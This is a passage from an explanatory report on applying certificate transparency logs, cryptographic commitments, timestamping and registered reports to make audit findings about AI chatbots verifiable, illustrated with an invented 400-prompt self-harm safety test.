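One hash is enough because the old root is also the node $N_{03}$ in the new tree. If the equation holds, the first four certificates are the same as before and in the same order. If the operator had since replaced $d_2$, the new tree's $N_{03}$ would differ from the saved $R_4$, and no one could find a value of $N_{47}$ that would make the equation hold.

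The check is more complicated when the old log didn't fill its part of the tree. If the log grows from three entries to eight, the operator has to send $L_2$, $L_3$, $N_{01}$ and $N_{47}$. The reader first rebuilds the old root as $\mathrm{node}(N_{01},L_2)$ to confirm that these two hashes belong to the log they remember. They then combine $L_2$ with $L_3$ and work up to $R_8$. A log with $n$ entries never needs more than $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1$ hashes for this, or 21 for a million entries.

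A consistency proof checks the integrity of every entry at once. In the invented example, the evaluator's newspaper had to keep one hash for each file. If it kept one tree head instead, it could detect a later change to any of the million entries under that tree head.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, an attack called a *split view*. The operator shows the log containing the bad certificate to the victim's browser or to anyone who checks that browser's receipts, and shows the domain's owner a log that omits it. Both logs grow properly, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds within its own tree.

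Two readers can expose an operator who shows them different versions of the log by comparing their signed tree heads. If the tree heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures prove the fraud. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who used the logs to "gossip", or exchange the tree heads they had seen, and left the method to a separate document. A draft of that document expired in 2018 without becoming a standard.

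Privacy was a large part of the difficulty, because a browser that asks a log about a particular certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. The logs also couldn't handle queries from every browser, as Hardenize, a web-security company, noted in describing Google's alternative. Google built its own infrastructure to check receipts, and at first enabled it only for people who already shared data with the company. It also runs a monitor that checks logs for missing entries and inconsistent trees, partly in near real time, according to slides on transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs. Together with the requirement for two log operators, these checks make a split view risky. But they leave much of the comparison to a single company, which is a weaker arrangement than Laurie and colleagues had in mind.

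A *witness* is an independent party that compares a log's tree heads on behalf of everyone else. It remembers the last tree head it saw, and when the operator presents a new one, it asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the log has added entries without changing the existing ones. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Readers don't have to talk to one another, and the witnesses learn nothing about what each reader looks up.

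Suppose there are five witnesses and every reader insists on four signatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. In general, if readers require $k$ signatures from the same $n$ witnesses, an operator needs at least

$$2k-n$$

dishonest ones to maintain a split view. A requirement of three out of five would be much weaker, since one dishonest witness could then be enough.

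Witnesses check only the tree's structure, not its entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log only grew, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are sound. It warns that people often complete only some of these and believe they have verified the log. A fraudulent certificate can pass the first three, because a log records false statements the same way it records true ones. Chrome's policy for ordinary certificates still doesn't require witnesses' signatures.

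### One flipped bit, and other ways for a log to end

The log's structure exposes every change, including accidental ones. On June 30, 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and computed a root that didn't match the one the operator had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. Ayer, who runs the monitor, computed the correct hash for that entry and flipped each of its bits in turn until one of the altered hashes matched a hash in the tree. The correct hash began with the byte b7 and the one in the tree with b6, according to the values Ayer posted to the log operators' mailing list. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped one of the hash's 256 bits.

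The operator couldn't repair the log. To make the entry match the wrong hash, it would have had to find a certificate with exactly that hash, which is infeasible. If it had published a corrected root for the same number of entries, there would have been two conflicting signed tree heads, the same evidence that would show that an operator was dishonest. The log stopped accepting new certificates, and browsers stopped relying on it.

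No website broke when Yeti 2022 failed. Each certificate carries receipts from several logs, and browser makers still give some weight to a receipt from a failed log if the log was in good standing when it signed. Seven other logs had failed before Yeti 2022, also without harm to web users. A log can fail without much damage only if there are other logs, so anyone who adopts this design for another purpose has to pay for more than one.

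Running a log became expensive as the number of certificates grew. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. Each six-month portion of a log took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and monitors that tried to read everything sometimes overloaded it. Operators of important logs had also exceeded the merge delay several times, and a log can lose its approved status for this.

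*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced RFC 6962 with RFC 9162, but operators and browser makers largely stayed with the original. They moved instead to a design that Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, suggested in 2023. A *static log* keeps the same Merkle tree but publishes it as ordinary files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which any web server can deliver and any cache can store. The operator also returns the receipt only once the submission is in the tree, so the receipt is normally no longer a promise to add it later. Chrome began accepting these logs in March 2025, with a maximum merge delay of one minute (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). At first every certificate still needed a receipt from a log of the old type, but Google's current policy no longer requires one.

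Several old logs closed during the changeover, not all by their operators' choice. In April 2025 Chrome retired two DigiCert logs after Google's audits found many certificates that had valid receipts but were still missing from the trees (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*). In July it retired another, Yeti 2025, because of what *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) described as unrecoverable errors. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting entries to its old logs in December 2025, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static ones.

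Logs also close routinely. Operators divide them by the expiry dates of the certificates they contain, and browsers no longer need a portion once its certificates have expired. When Roos (2026) announced in *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* that a batch of these would go offline on June 4, 2026, Valsorda asked for copies of the ones that a volunteer archive hadn't yet captured. A Merkle tree can show that a surviving copy is genuine, but somebody has to keep the copy. Certificates expire within months or a few years, while a report that an AI system harmed someone may matter in court long after that.

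### Owners with a reason to look

An entry in one of these logs records only that a particular authority signed a particular certificate for a particular domain. Software can check the signature. According to transparency.dev, only the domain's owner knows whether anyone there asked for the certificate. The owner also has a reason to care, because a stranger with a valid certificate may be able to impersonate the site. A claim such as "These 31 answers were dangerous" is much harder to verify, because no software can settle it and the lab best placed to investigate has a motive to reject it.

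The arrangement worked well in the autumn of 2026. Attackers took over the systems that manage three national domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and redirected addresses under them. They used this control to obtain certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) found no reason to blame the issuing authorities, because the attackers appeared on the internet to control the domains. After blocking the certificates for its own sites, Google searched the logs for others and blocked those too, including some for domains whose owners might not have been checking the logs.

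Cloudflare, though well equipped to monitor the public logs, missed unauthorized certificates for one of its own addresses for well over a year. The address, 1.1.1.1, hosts a public service that translates domain names into the numerical addresses computers use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for it without permission, all of which appeared in the public logs. Fina said they were for internal testing. It revoked some within minutes, but others stayed valid for weeks or months.

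Nobody reported the certificates until September 1, 2025, when someone posted about them on Hacker News. Two reports sent to Cloudflare's disclosure programme over the next two days did not reach the right team. A third, on a public mailing list, reached the team on September 3, and Fina had revoked every remaining certificate by the following morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

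Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells its customers alerts about certificates in their names. It gave three reasons for missing these bad certificates. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It owned so many names that staff couldn't keep up with the legitimate certificates, and it hadn't built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. The cryptography worked, and the evidence was public, authentic and complete for about eighteen months, but it was no use until a person read it.

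The dispute that followed was short. A public *Incident Report* on the case gave serial numbers, links to the logged certificates and the clauses of the industry's rules that Fina appeared to have broken. Anyone could follow a link and see the address 1.1.1.1 in a certificate that Fina had signed. Fina could have contested the claim, but its reply described an error in entering addresses and didn't deny issuing the certificates.

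Smaller companies mostly pay someone else to monitor the logs, or rely on free search sites. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) compared the results of five monitoring services for 6,000 popular websites, using about three million certificates from 88 logs. None of the five could guarantee a complete set of certificates for a domain, and for some domains even the five combined probably missed some. Monitoring the logs themselves was impractical for ordinary domain owners, who would have had to process about five million records, or 28 GB, every day.

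A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is present but gives no short proof that a search returned every match, so an operator or monitoring service can leave a bad certificate out of its search results while the log itself remains consistent. To rule this out, someone has to download every entry and check the total against the signed tree head. Static logs make that easier, and the study predates them, so its figures describe older tools. Still, in 2025, twelve certificates had been logged but had not come to the owner's attention.

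### Browsers with the power to punish

In September 2015, Google staff noticed a precertificate for google.com in the logs. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the world's largest certificate authorities, had created it without Google's knowledge. Symantec called it a test, dismissed employees and published an audit that listed 23 such certificates. Google's staff checked the logs again and found more within minutes. Symantec then looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

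Symantec's first count of improper certificates was wrong, and outsiders could show this without access to its files. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 Ayer found another group of improper certificates in the logs. The inquiry that followed turned to the partners that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates, and Google concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec disputed the figure and said that only 127 had been improperly issued. Both companies could see the same log entries, but they disagreed about what to infer from the poor supervision of those partners, which no log could settle.

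Google could act without settling it. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, and by then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Google had this power because customers have little reason to buy certificates that the most popular browser rejects. Few critics of an AI company have comparable power over it.

Browsers' power to reject certificates also largely solves the problem of completeness. Nothing in a Merkle tree forces anyone to add a record, but authorities log their certificates because customers won't pay for ones that browsers reject. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has required logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 30, 2018. An authority could still quietly issue an unlogged certificate for software that doesn't check, so Google required the authorities on its list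 to start logging everything by June 15, 2026. DigiCert told customers that this would include its test certificates.

The rule wouldn't have applied to Fina, which isn't on Chrome's list. Microsoft trusted Fina, so some Windows software would have accepted its certificates for 1.1.1.1. Most programs that look up domain names don't require log receipts. Fina logged the certificates anyway, and Cloudflare said it was lucky that they were discovered. If nobody rejects unlogged records, the log contains only what people choose to submit.

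Browser makers also use the logs to date certificates independently. In October 2026 a security researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated eight of its key pairs with almost no randomness, so that anyone could work out the private keys. Google blocked those keys at once. When eMudhra didn't give satisfactory answers about how it managed its other keys, Google announced a cut-off, described in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Chrome would reject certificates under the company's remaining root if their earliest log receipt was dated after November 16, 2026, and continue to accept older ones. An authority could backdate a certificate, since it writes the issue date itself, but it can't backdate a receipt signed by another organisation's log. An evaluator who had to prove that a scoring rule existed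 before the results would need a similarly independent timestamp.

Google now plans to make logging part of the certificate itself. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are much larger than today's, and sending several with every connection would slow the web down. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes *Merkle Tree Certificates* to avoid this. An authority would put potentially millions of certificates into one tree and sign only its head, and each site would present a short inclusion proof instead of a chain of signatures. A certificate would be valid only if it had an entry in the tree, so browsers would no longer have to accept a promise that the entry will appear later.

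The authority itself would sign the tree, which makes split views a more pressing concern. The plan includes "mirroring cosigners", outside parties that keep copies of the tree and countersign it. Organisations that want to become authorities could first prove their reliability by serving as cosigners. These cosigners closely resemble witnesses, which the original system never required.

The schedule has become tighter. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, says that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, on March 15, 2027, and that Google is working to make the new certificates available very early that year. RFC 6962 allows logs to sign their tree heads with the same type of key. Google's deadline doesn't apply to the logs' keys, but if forging such signatures ever becomes practical, a tree head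 that several independent parties saved at the time will be much better evidence than one that surfaces later with only the operator's signature.

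## Recording audit findings in a public log

Certificate logs can publish every entry in full because web certificates are already public. An evaluator can't publish a test in full, because the lab could use the prompts to prepare its chatbot, and transcripts of dangerous advice may themselves be dangerous. A log of findings therefore needs entries that let readers verify that a record existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, without revealing its contents.

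### Commitments and random values

A plain hash hides a long file well, but it hides a short answer badly because anyone can hash every possible answer and see which one matches. If the evaluator logs the hash of a yes-or-no answer to "Did the chatbot name a method of self-harm?", there are only two possibilities to try. Logging the hash of the number of dangerous results out of 400 is hardly safer, because a laptop can hash all 401 possible values in an instant.

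The remedy is to put a long random value in front of the message before hashing:

$$c=\text{SHA-256}(r\,\|\,m).$$

Here $m$ is the message, $r$ is a secret string of, say, 32 random bytes, and $c$ is the commitment that goes into the log. Someone who guesses "yes" now also has to guess $r$, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. To open the commitment, the evaluator publishes $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $c$. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private models, requires a commitment to be *hiding*, meaning that $c$ reveals nothing about $m$, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same $c$ to a different message.

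The log's rules must fix the length of the random value $r$. Otherwise an evaluator who committed to "not dangerous" could later claim that "not " was the end of $r$ and that the message was just "dangerous", and the hash would still match.

An evaluator who loses $r$ can never open the commitment. If each transcript has its own random value, the evaluator can open some transcripts and keep others closed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) introduces NoCherry, a protocol for auditing private datasets that uses a separate random value for each item. A laptop running it committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second.

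### What a timestamp proves

A commitment does not record when it was made. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a service that receives a document's hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result. The customer keeps the signed certificate, and the service never sees the document. Because a dishonest service could sign a false date, Haber and Stornetta also numbered the certificates and included information from each one in the next. To insert a false certificate between numbers 811 and 812, the service would have to change number 812, which another customer already holds.

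*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) combines many hashes into a tree and suggests printing each day's root in a newspaper, since libraries keep old newspapers. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes a photograph of Haber with one of Surety's hashes in the New York Times.

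An evaluator today can use either an authority or a blockchain to timestamp a hash. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, defines a protocol in which an authority that everyone trusts signs the hash together with the time. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) points out that the authority's old timestamps stay valid if it closes in an orderly way, but not if it has to revoke its key because of a theft.

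OpenTimestamps, a free service, avoids relying on a single authority by combining many hashes into a Merkle tree and putting the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Its developer, Todd, estimates that its timestamps are very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. Confirmation takes a few hours. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, show that the program adds a random 128-bit value before it sends a hash, so the servers can't guess the contents of a short file.

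All these methods prove that a file existed by a certain date. They don't prove who wrote it, because anyone can timestamp anyone's file, or that its content is true. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in an online chat last year. A person who had foreseen the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat and later produced whichever was useful.

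A timestamp also proves only that a record existed by a given time. If the evaluator timestamps a test plan on 1 March, the test could still have taken place in February. Bayer and colleagues explain that to prove something happened after a given moment, a record has to contain something nobody could have predicted before then. One convenient source is a randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new random number every few seconds. After logging the plan, the evaluator could copy the beacon's next number into a metadata field of each request, if the lab's API has one. If the lab's server logs or a notary's record show that number, the model answered those requests after the plan was logged, though the evaluator could still have rehearsed the test in February.

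Lawsuits over AI harm may continue after today's hash functions are broken. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing an old timestamp with a newer method before the old method is broken. Their 1992 paper corrected an error in the procedure by requiring the customer to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. Renewing the certificate alone fails if someone later learns to construct two documents with the same hash.

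### SCITT, a general design for logs of statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has published a design for logs that can record almost any signed statement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, or RFC 9943, call it SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. They wrote it for software suppliers, but its parts would suit an AI finding:

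1. The *issuer*, here the evaluator, writes a statement, attaches their own name and an identifier for the subject, and signs all of it. This is the *signed statement*.
2. The *transparency service*, which operates the log, checks the signature and applies its *registration policy*, the rules about which statements it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the log contains it. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

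The service also has to record its policy in the log. If an operator refused a statement from an evaluator who had criticised a lab, the evaluator could check the statement against the rules in force that day.

A statement can contain just the hash of a large or sensitive file. Different issuers can make conflicting statements about the same subject, so the lab could register a reply to the finding. An issuer who discovers a mistake can register a new statement that supersedes the old one, but the old one stays in the log.

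Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false. Issuers can register some statements and withhold others, and entries don't have to appear in the order in which their issuers signed them. The service also records registration times itself, so the same operator manages the evidence and its dates. Fassbender's draft, an individual proposal that the Task Force hasn't adopted, would therefore anchor each statement's hash in Bitcoin.

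An evaluator who doesn't want to wait for a specialised log could use Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Its public log, Rekor, lets developers check whether anyone else has signed a program in their name. Each entry links an identity, such as an email address, to a signature on a file's hash. The file could also be a test plan, though a short plan would need a random value added so that nobody could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

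Rekor would provide only basic support for recording findings. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the current version accepts only two types of entry, doesn't store the statements behind them and leaves timestamps to a separate service. Sigstore periodically starts new logs and freezes old ones, so the evaluator has to keep the proof of inclusion with the files. Sigstore announced that witnesses would come later, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now describes them as built in. But Rekor doesn't require evaluators to number their tests or report how each one ended.

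### The 400-prompt test in the log

In the invented example, the evaluator could make four entries:

| Date | What the log shows | What stays hidden behind commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, before testing | Evaluator's name, "test 7", outcome due by 30 June | Lab's name, prompts, attempts per prompt, scoring rules |
| 3 March, after testing | "Test 7, 4,000 requests" | Every request and response, including errors |
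| 5 May, notice to the lab | "Test 7, notice sent" | Draft report and a list of the files sent |
| 9 June, publication | Lab's name, hash of the report, random values for the opened files | Transcripts too dangerous to publish |

The entry on 1 March should be precise enough to settle later arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires four elements before anyone reaches a verdict: the version of the policy in question, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Here the decision rule might count a prompt as dangerous if at least one of ten answers names a method of self-harm. The published 7.75% would then be an honest figure, because the evaluator had said in advance that it meant one dangerous answer in ten attempts. (Whether that rule is a sensible one is a matter for reviewers.)

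The lab's name stays hidden at first so that the lab can't watch for the test. Someone at the lab might still connect 4,000 odd requests on 3 March with a log entry for 4,000 requests that evening. Birkholz and colleagues warn of a related leak, in which someone compares a log with the databases kept alongside it to work out the order in which files were built, signed and uploaded. The evaluator could withhold the count until the notice in May, but this would weaken the record for March.

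The evaluator should make the second entry before anyone scores the answers, so that it can't drop transcripts that spoil the result. The May entry is a commitment to the files the evaluator sent the lab. If the lab says in June that it never saw the transcripts, the evaluator can open that commitment, but only a receipt signed by the lab would show that the files arrived.

If most of the transcripts have to stay private, a randomness beacon can choose which ones outside clinicians read. In NoCherry, the holder of the data registers a commitment to every item with several independent servers, and a beacon value that appears seconds later determines the sample. Neither the holder nor the reviewers can influence the choice, provided the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest. A selected item that the holder can't or won't open counts as a failure.

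### Committing to many results and revealing one

Each commitment in the log may be genuine while the log as a whole misleads. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 separate tests on a harmless chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of looking alarming by luck. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The evaluator commits to all 20 results but opens only the alarming one. To a reader who sees only the opened commitment, the work looks like a careful study with a plan dated before the test.

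Random samples have the same weakness. Karamuk and colleagues consider a set of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A random 10% sample misses all ten about 35% of the time. If the holder secretly registers five versions of the set, perhaps by reordering the items, and presents only the version with the best sample, the chance of missing all ten rises to 88%.

Psychologists have had this problem with their own study registries. *How to Crack Pre-registration* describes researchers who repeat an experiment until it works, or report only the data that fit. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* notes that in 2014 the Open Science Framework, a popular registry, let researchers create any number of private registrations and decide after seeing the results which to make public.

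Named issuers help, because an evaluator who can create a new identity for every test can avoid accumulating closed commitments under one name. Signing keys are free, so the registration policy has to tie each key to an accountable person or organisation. In the planned first use of NoCherry, each institution gets one identity by invitation. This would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators, who include journalists and volunteers. A campaign group could also still ask a friendly organisation to run the other 19 tests.

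Numbering makes gaps visible. NoCherry's servers accept only one commitment for each combination of key, series and number, and a reader can query the servers to see which commitment they hold. The holder learns the result of the draw before anyone else and could otherwise abandon a bad result, blame a server failure and start again under another number. In the log of AI findings, test 7 would imply six earlier tests. If four of them are still closed a year later, readers can ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a lab that fixed the problem and asked for more time.

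A stricter approach requires the evaluator to log every test before running it, with a date by which they must report an outcome. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, counts every audit that starts against an error budget set in advance, even if the audit never finishes. With a budget of 5% for 20 tests, an equal split would leave 0.25% for each. A result would have to be much more extreme to count as alarming, and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the series would stay below 5%.

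These rules all depend on the evaluator making the first entry. An evaluator can rehearse the whole test in February, see which prompts work and register only those in March. The log can't show the rehearsal because, as Zhao notes of agents' logs, no field reveals an event that nobody wrote down. The lab's count of requests might show it if the evaluator used accounts that the lab can identify. If the lab says "You sent us these prompts three weeks before your plan", a third party could check that claim against the lab's server logs.

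Labs may also be selective, for example by commissioning five private audits and mentioning only the two that went well. Brundage and colleagues found that the summaries labs publish with new models often refer to outside evaluators only in general terms. The reporting format proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether anyone ran evaluations on earlier versions without reporting them, and a place for hashes of private test plans. A log of intentions would make the answer to that question easier to check, if labs had to use the log for the audits they pay for.

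### Who could play the browser's part

In Blauzvern, in *The Architecture of Accountability*, a slide deck by a Google engineer who works on Sigstore, a transparency system has four roles. A *claimant* makes a claim, a *believer* relies on it, a *verifier* checks it, and an *arbiter* acts when it is false. One of Blauzvern's examples is a public log of meals kept for a nutritionist, with question marks for the verifier and the arbiter. A log of AI findings would have nearly the same gaps:

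| Role | Web certificates | Findings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | Evaluator |
| Believer | Browser | Readers, customers, officials |
| Verifier | Domain's owner | Clinicians or other experts, if someone pays them |
| Arbiter | Browser maker | Nobody so far |

Software could do part of the verifier's job by checking that every intention has an outcome, that the numbers have no gaps and that the published files match their commitments. Similar checks already work for the programming language Go, whose public log lists a hash for each version of each software package. Anyone can check that no version has two hashes, according to transparency.dev. Clinicians would still have to judge the answers.

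Journals could most easily enforce advance registration for academic studies. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered in advance, and a journal could do the same with tests of AI systems. But many findings about AI appear in newspapers or on evaluators' own websites, where an editor would have to give up a story to enforce the rule.

Regulators would have more power over the audits that labs commission. If a law required safety evidence, the regulator could ignore any audit without a logged intention to conduct it, much as Chrome rejects a certificate without receipts. Insurers could do the same when setting a lab's premium. Neither would have much influence over a critic who wants nothing from them.

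Incident databases and courts should be more cautious about rejecting reports that weren't logged in advance. A parent who finds a dangerous conversation on a child's phone wasn't planning a test, so had nothing to log beforehand. A database that rejected unlogged reports would miss many real injuries and give labs a new reason to dismiss the people who suffered them. It would be safer to accept both kinds of report and label each as a planned test or an unplanned incident.

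*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) suggests a way to punish misconduct without an outside authority. Participants in its proposed testing platform would put down a deposit, reviewers would see small random parts of live tests, and the platform would publish each test in full after retiring it. People with poor reputations would lose their place. This might work for professional evaluators who want to belong, but a deposit could keep out small groups.

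### Operators, witnesses and false accusations

A log of findings would be far smaller than one for web certificates, with perhaps thousands of entries a year instead of millions a day. Storage would cost very little, but staff would still have to check identities and answer complaints. A university, a library or a standards institute could run one. At least two organizations should run logs, so that an evaluator rejected by one can submit findings to another.

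Labs would make good witnesses. A witness checks only that new entries are added without altering earlier ones, so a lab in this role couldn't block an accusation, and it would have a strong reason to catch an operator who quietly rewrites one. If the five witnesses were two labs, two evaluators and a university, and readers required four signatures, an operator would need three dishonest witnesses to show different readers conflicting versions of the log (a split view). No single group would have that many.

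An operator can't remove a false accusation from an append-only log without leaving evidence of the change. If the log held full reports, a court order to delete one could force the operator to choose between obeying the court and keeping the log intact. A log that holds only commitments and neutral labels such as "test 7" is much safer. The publisher can post the report on an ordinary website and correct it or take it down there, and a stranger can learn nothing from the hash left in the log. This also protects people whose private conversations are in the transcripts, provided that the evaluator used random values in the commitments and later destroys those values along with the transcript files.

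A receipt may also make a false report look more credible. Abak (2026) proposes a format for records of AI decisions in *AIREP* and warns that someone with a valid key can correctly sign a false report and leave out events that matter. An evaluator who advertises a finding as "cryptographically verified" when the log has verified only a signature and a date would mislead most readers. Log operators could forbid such wording in their terms of use.

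### Legal weight in the United States and the European Union

Before an American court considers a digital record, the party offering it usually has to show that the record is what they say it is. Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence let a written certification from a qualified person replace a witness at this stage. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. That process is often a comparison of hashes.

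In the example, a technician could certify under Rule 902(14) that the transcripts in court have the same hash as the file on the evaluator's computer. Someone who understands the log could try to certify its receipt under Rule 902(13). The evaluator must notify the lab beforehand so it can prepare a challenge. According to *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)*, the other side can still object on different grounds, such as relevance or hearsay (an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it asserts is true). The lab could also argue that the evaluator invented the transcripts before hashing them.

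Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp merely because it is electronic or comes from an unapproved provider. For a *qualified* timestamp, from a provider that a national authority supervises, the court must also presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data haven't changed. The burden of proof about the date would then shift from the evaluator to the lab.

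A 2024 amendment extended this approach to electronic ledgers, which can include transparency logs. Records in a qualified ledger are legally presumed to be unaltered and in the correct chronological order. A university's log wouldn't qualify unless a qualified provider ran it, and Fassbender acknowledges that a Bitcoin anchor also lacks the presumption given to qualified timestamps. An evaluator who expects a dispute in Europe can get a qualified timestamp for the same commitment recorded in the public log.

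## Registered reports: fixing the method before the result

A timestamp can show that an evaluator's plan existed on 1 March, but not that the plan was good or that the evaluator followed it. Medical researchers and psychologists have been depositing dated plans for years, and some have compared the plans with the published papers. These comparisons are probably the best guide to what AI evaluators can expect.

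### Twenty ways to analyse one test

The evaluator who ran 20 separate tests on a harmless chatbot had a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An evaluator can have a similar problem with a single test.

Suppose the evaluator sends the 400 prompts to a rival chatbot as well, and wants to know which of the two is more dangerous. There are five reasonable definitions of "dangerous", two ways to treat answers that break off midway, and two ways to combine the ten attempts at each prompt. That makes

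$$5\times2\times2=20$$

possible comparisons. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the two chatbots are equally safe, about one of the 20 comparisons will be significant on average. The comparisons all use the same answers, so they aren't independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is probably lower than 64%. It is still well above 5%.

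This can happen even when the evaluator is honest. They might read the answers, choose the definition that seems to fit those answers best, and run one comparison. Different answers would have led them to choose a different definition, so the comparisons they didn't run still matter.

AI experiments offer more of these choices than most experiments do. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as a check on each other.

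Splitting the 5% among the comparisons, as with a series of tests, would correct for this, but only if readers know there were 20. They can learn the number from a plan written in advance.

### Preregistration, trial registries and registered reports

*Preregistration* means depositing a dated copy of a study's hypotheses and methods before anyone knows the results. Researchers typically use a website such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. Usually nobody reviews the plan, so a vague or foolish one gets the same timestamp as a careful one.

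A *trial registry* is a public database of medical trials. Each entry describes a trial's design and names its primary outcome, the measure by which the trial will succeed or fail. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov. The US National Library of Medicine launched it in 2000, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). A registry helps with completeness as well as order, because it lists trials whose results never appear. Registration spread slowly, even though medical journals threatened to reject unregistered trials. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the share of trials registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015.

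A *registered report* is an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. In *Registered reports* (2019), Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot trace the idea to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s.

The review has two stages:

1. The authors submit their question, any preliminary evidence and the full method. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it, and they can ask for changes. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results.
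2. The authors carry out the study and add the results. Reviewers now check whether the authors did what they had proposed and whether they interpreted the results responsibly. They can't reject the article because the results are dull or unwelcome.

Between the stages, authors can make only minor changes to the protocol, and only with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

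In the invented example, a first-stage reviewer would probably notice that the evaluator counts a prompt as dangerous if any one of ten answers names a method of self-harm. Readers could easily mistake the resulting 7.75% for the risk of a single answer, so the reviewer might ask for the rate per answer as well as the rate per prompt. A clinician might add that a chatbot can have a good reason to name a method, such as urging someone to give their pills to a friend. In February nobody knows which side this point will help, but if the lab made it in June, it would sound like an excuse and the evaluator would be reluctant to accept it.

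A sealed plan in a public log shows only that the plan came before the results. First-stage review also strengthens the conclusions, because experts examine the definition of danger before the evaluator uses it to measure anything. The promise to publish whatever the result gives the evaluator less reason to bury a reassuring one.

### Fewer positive results

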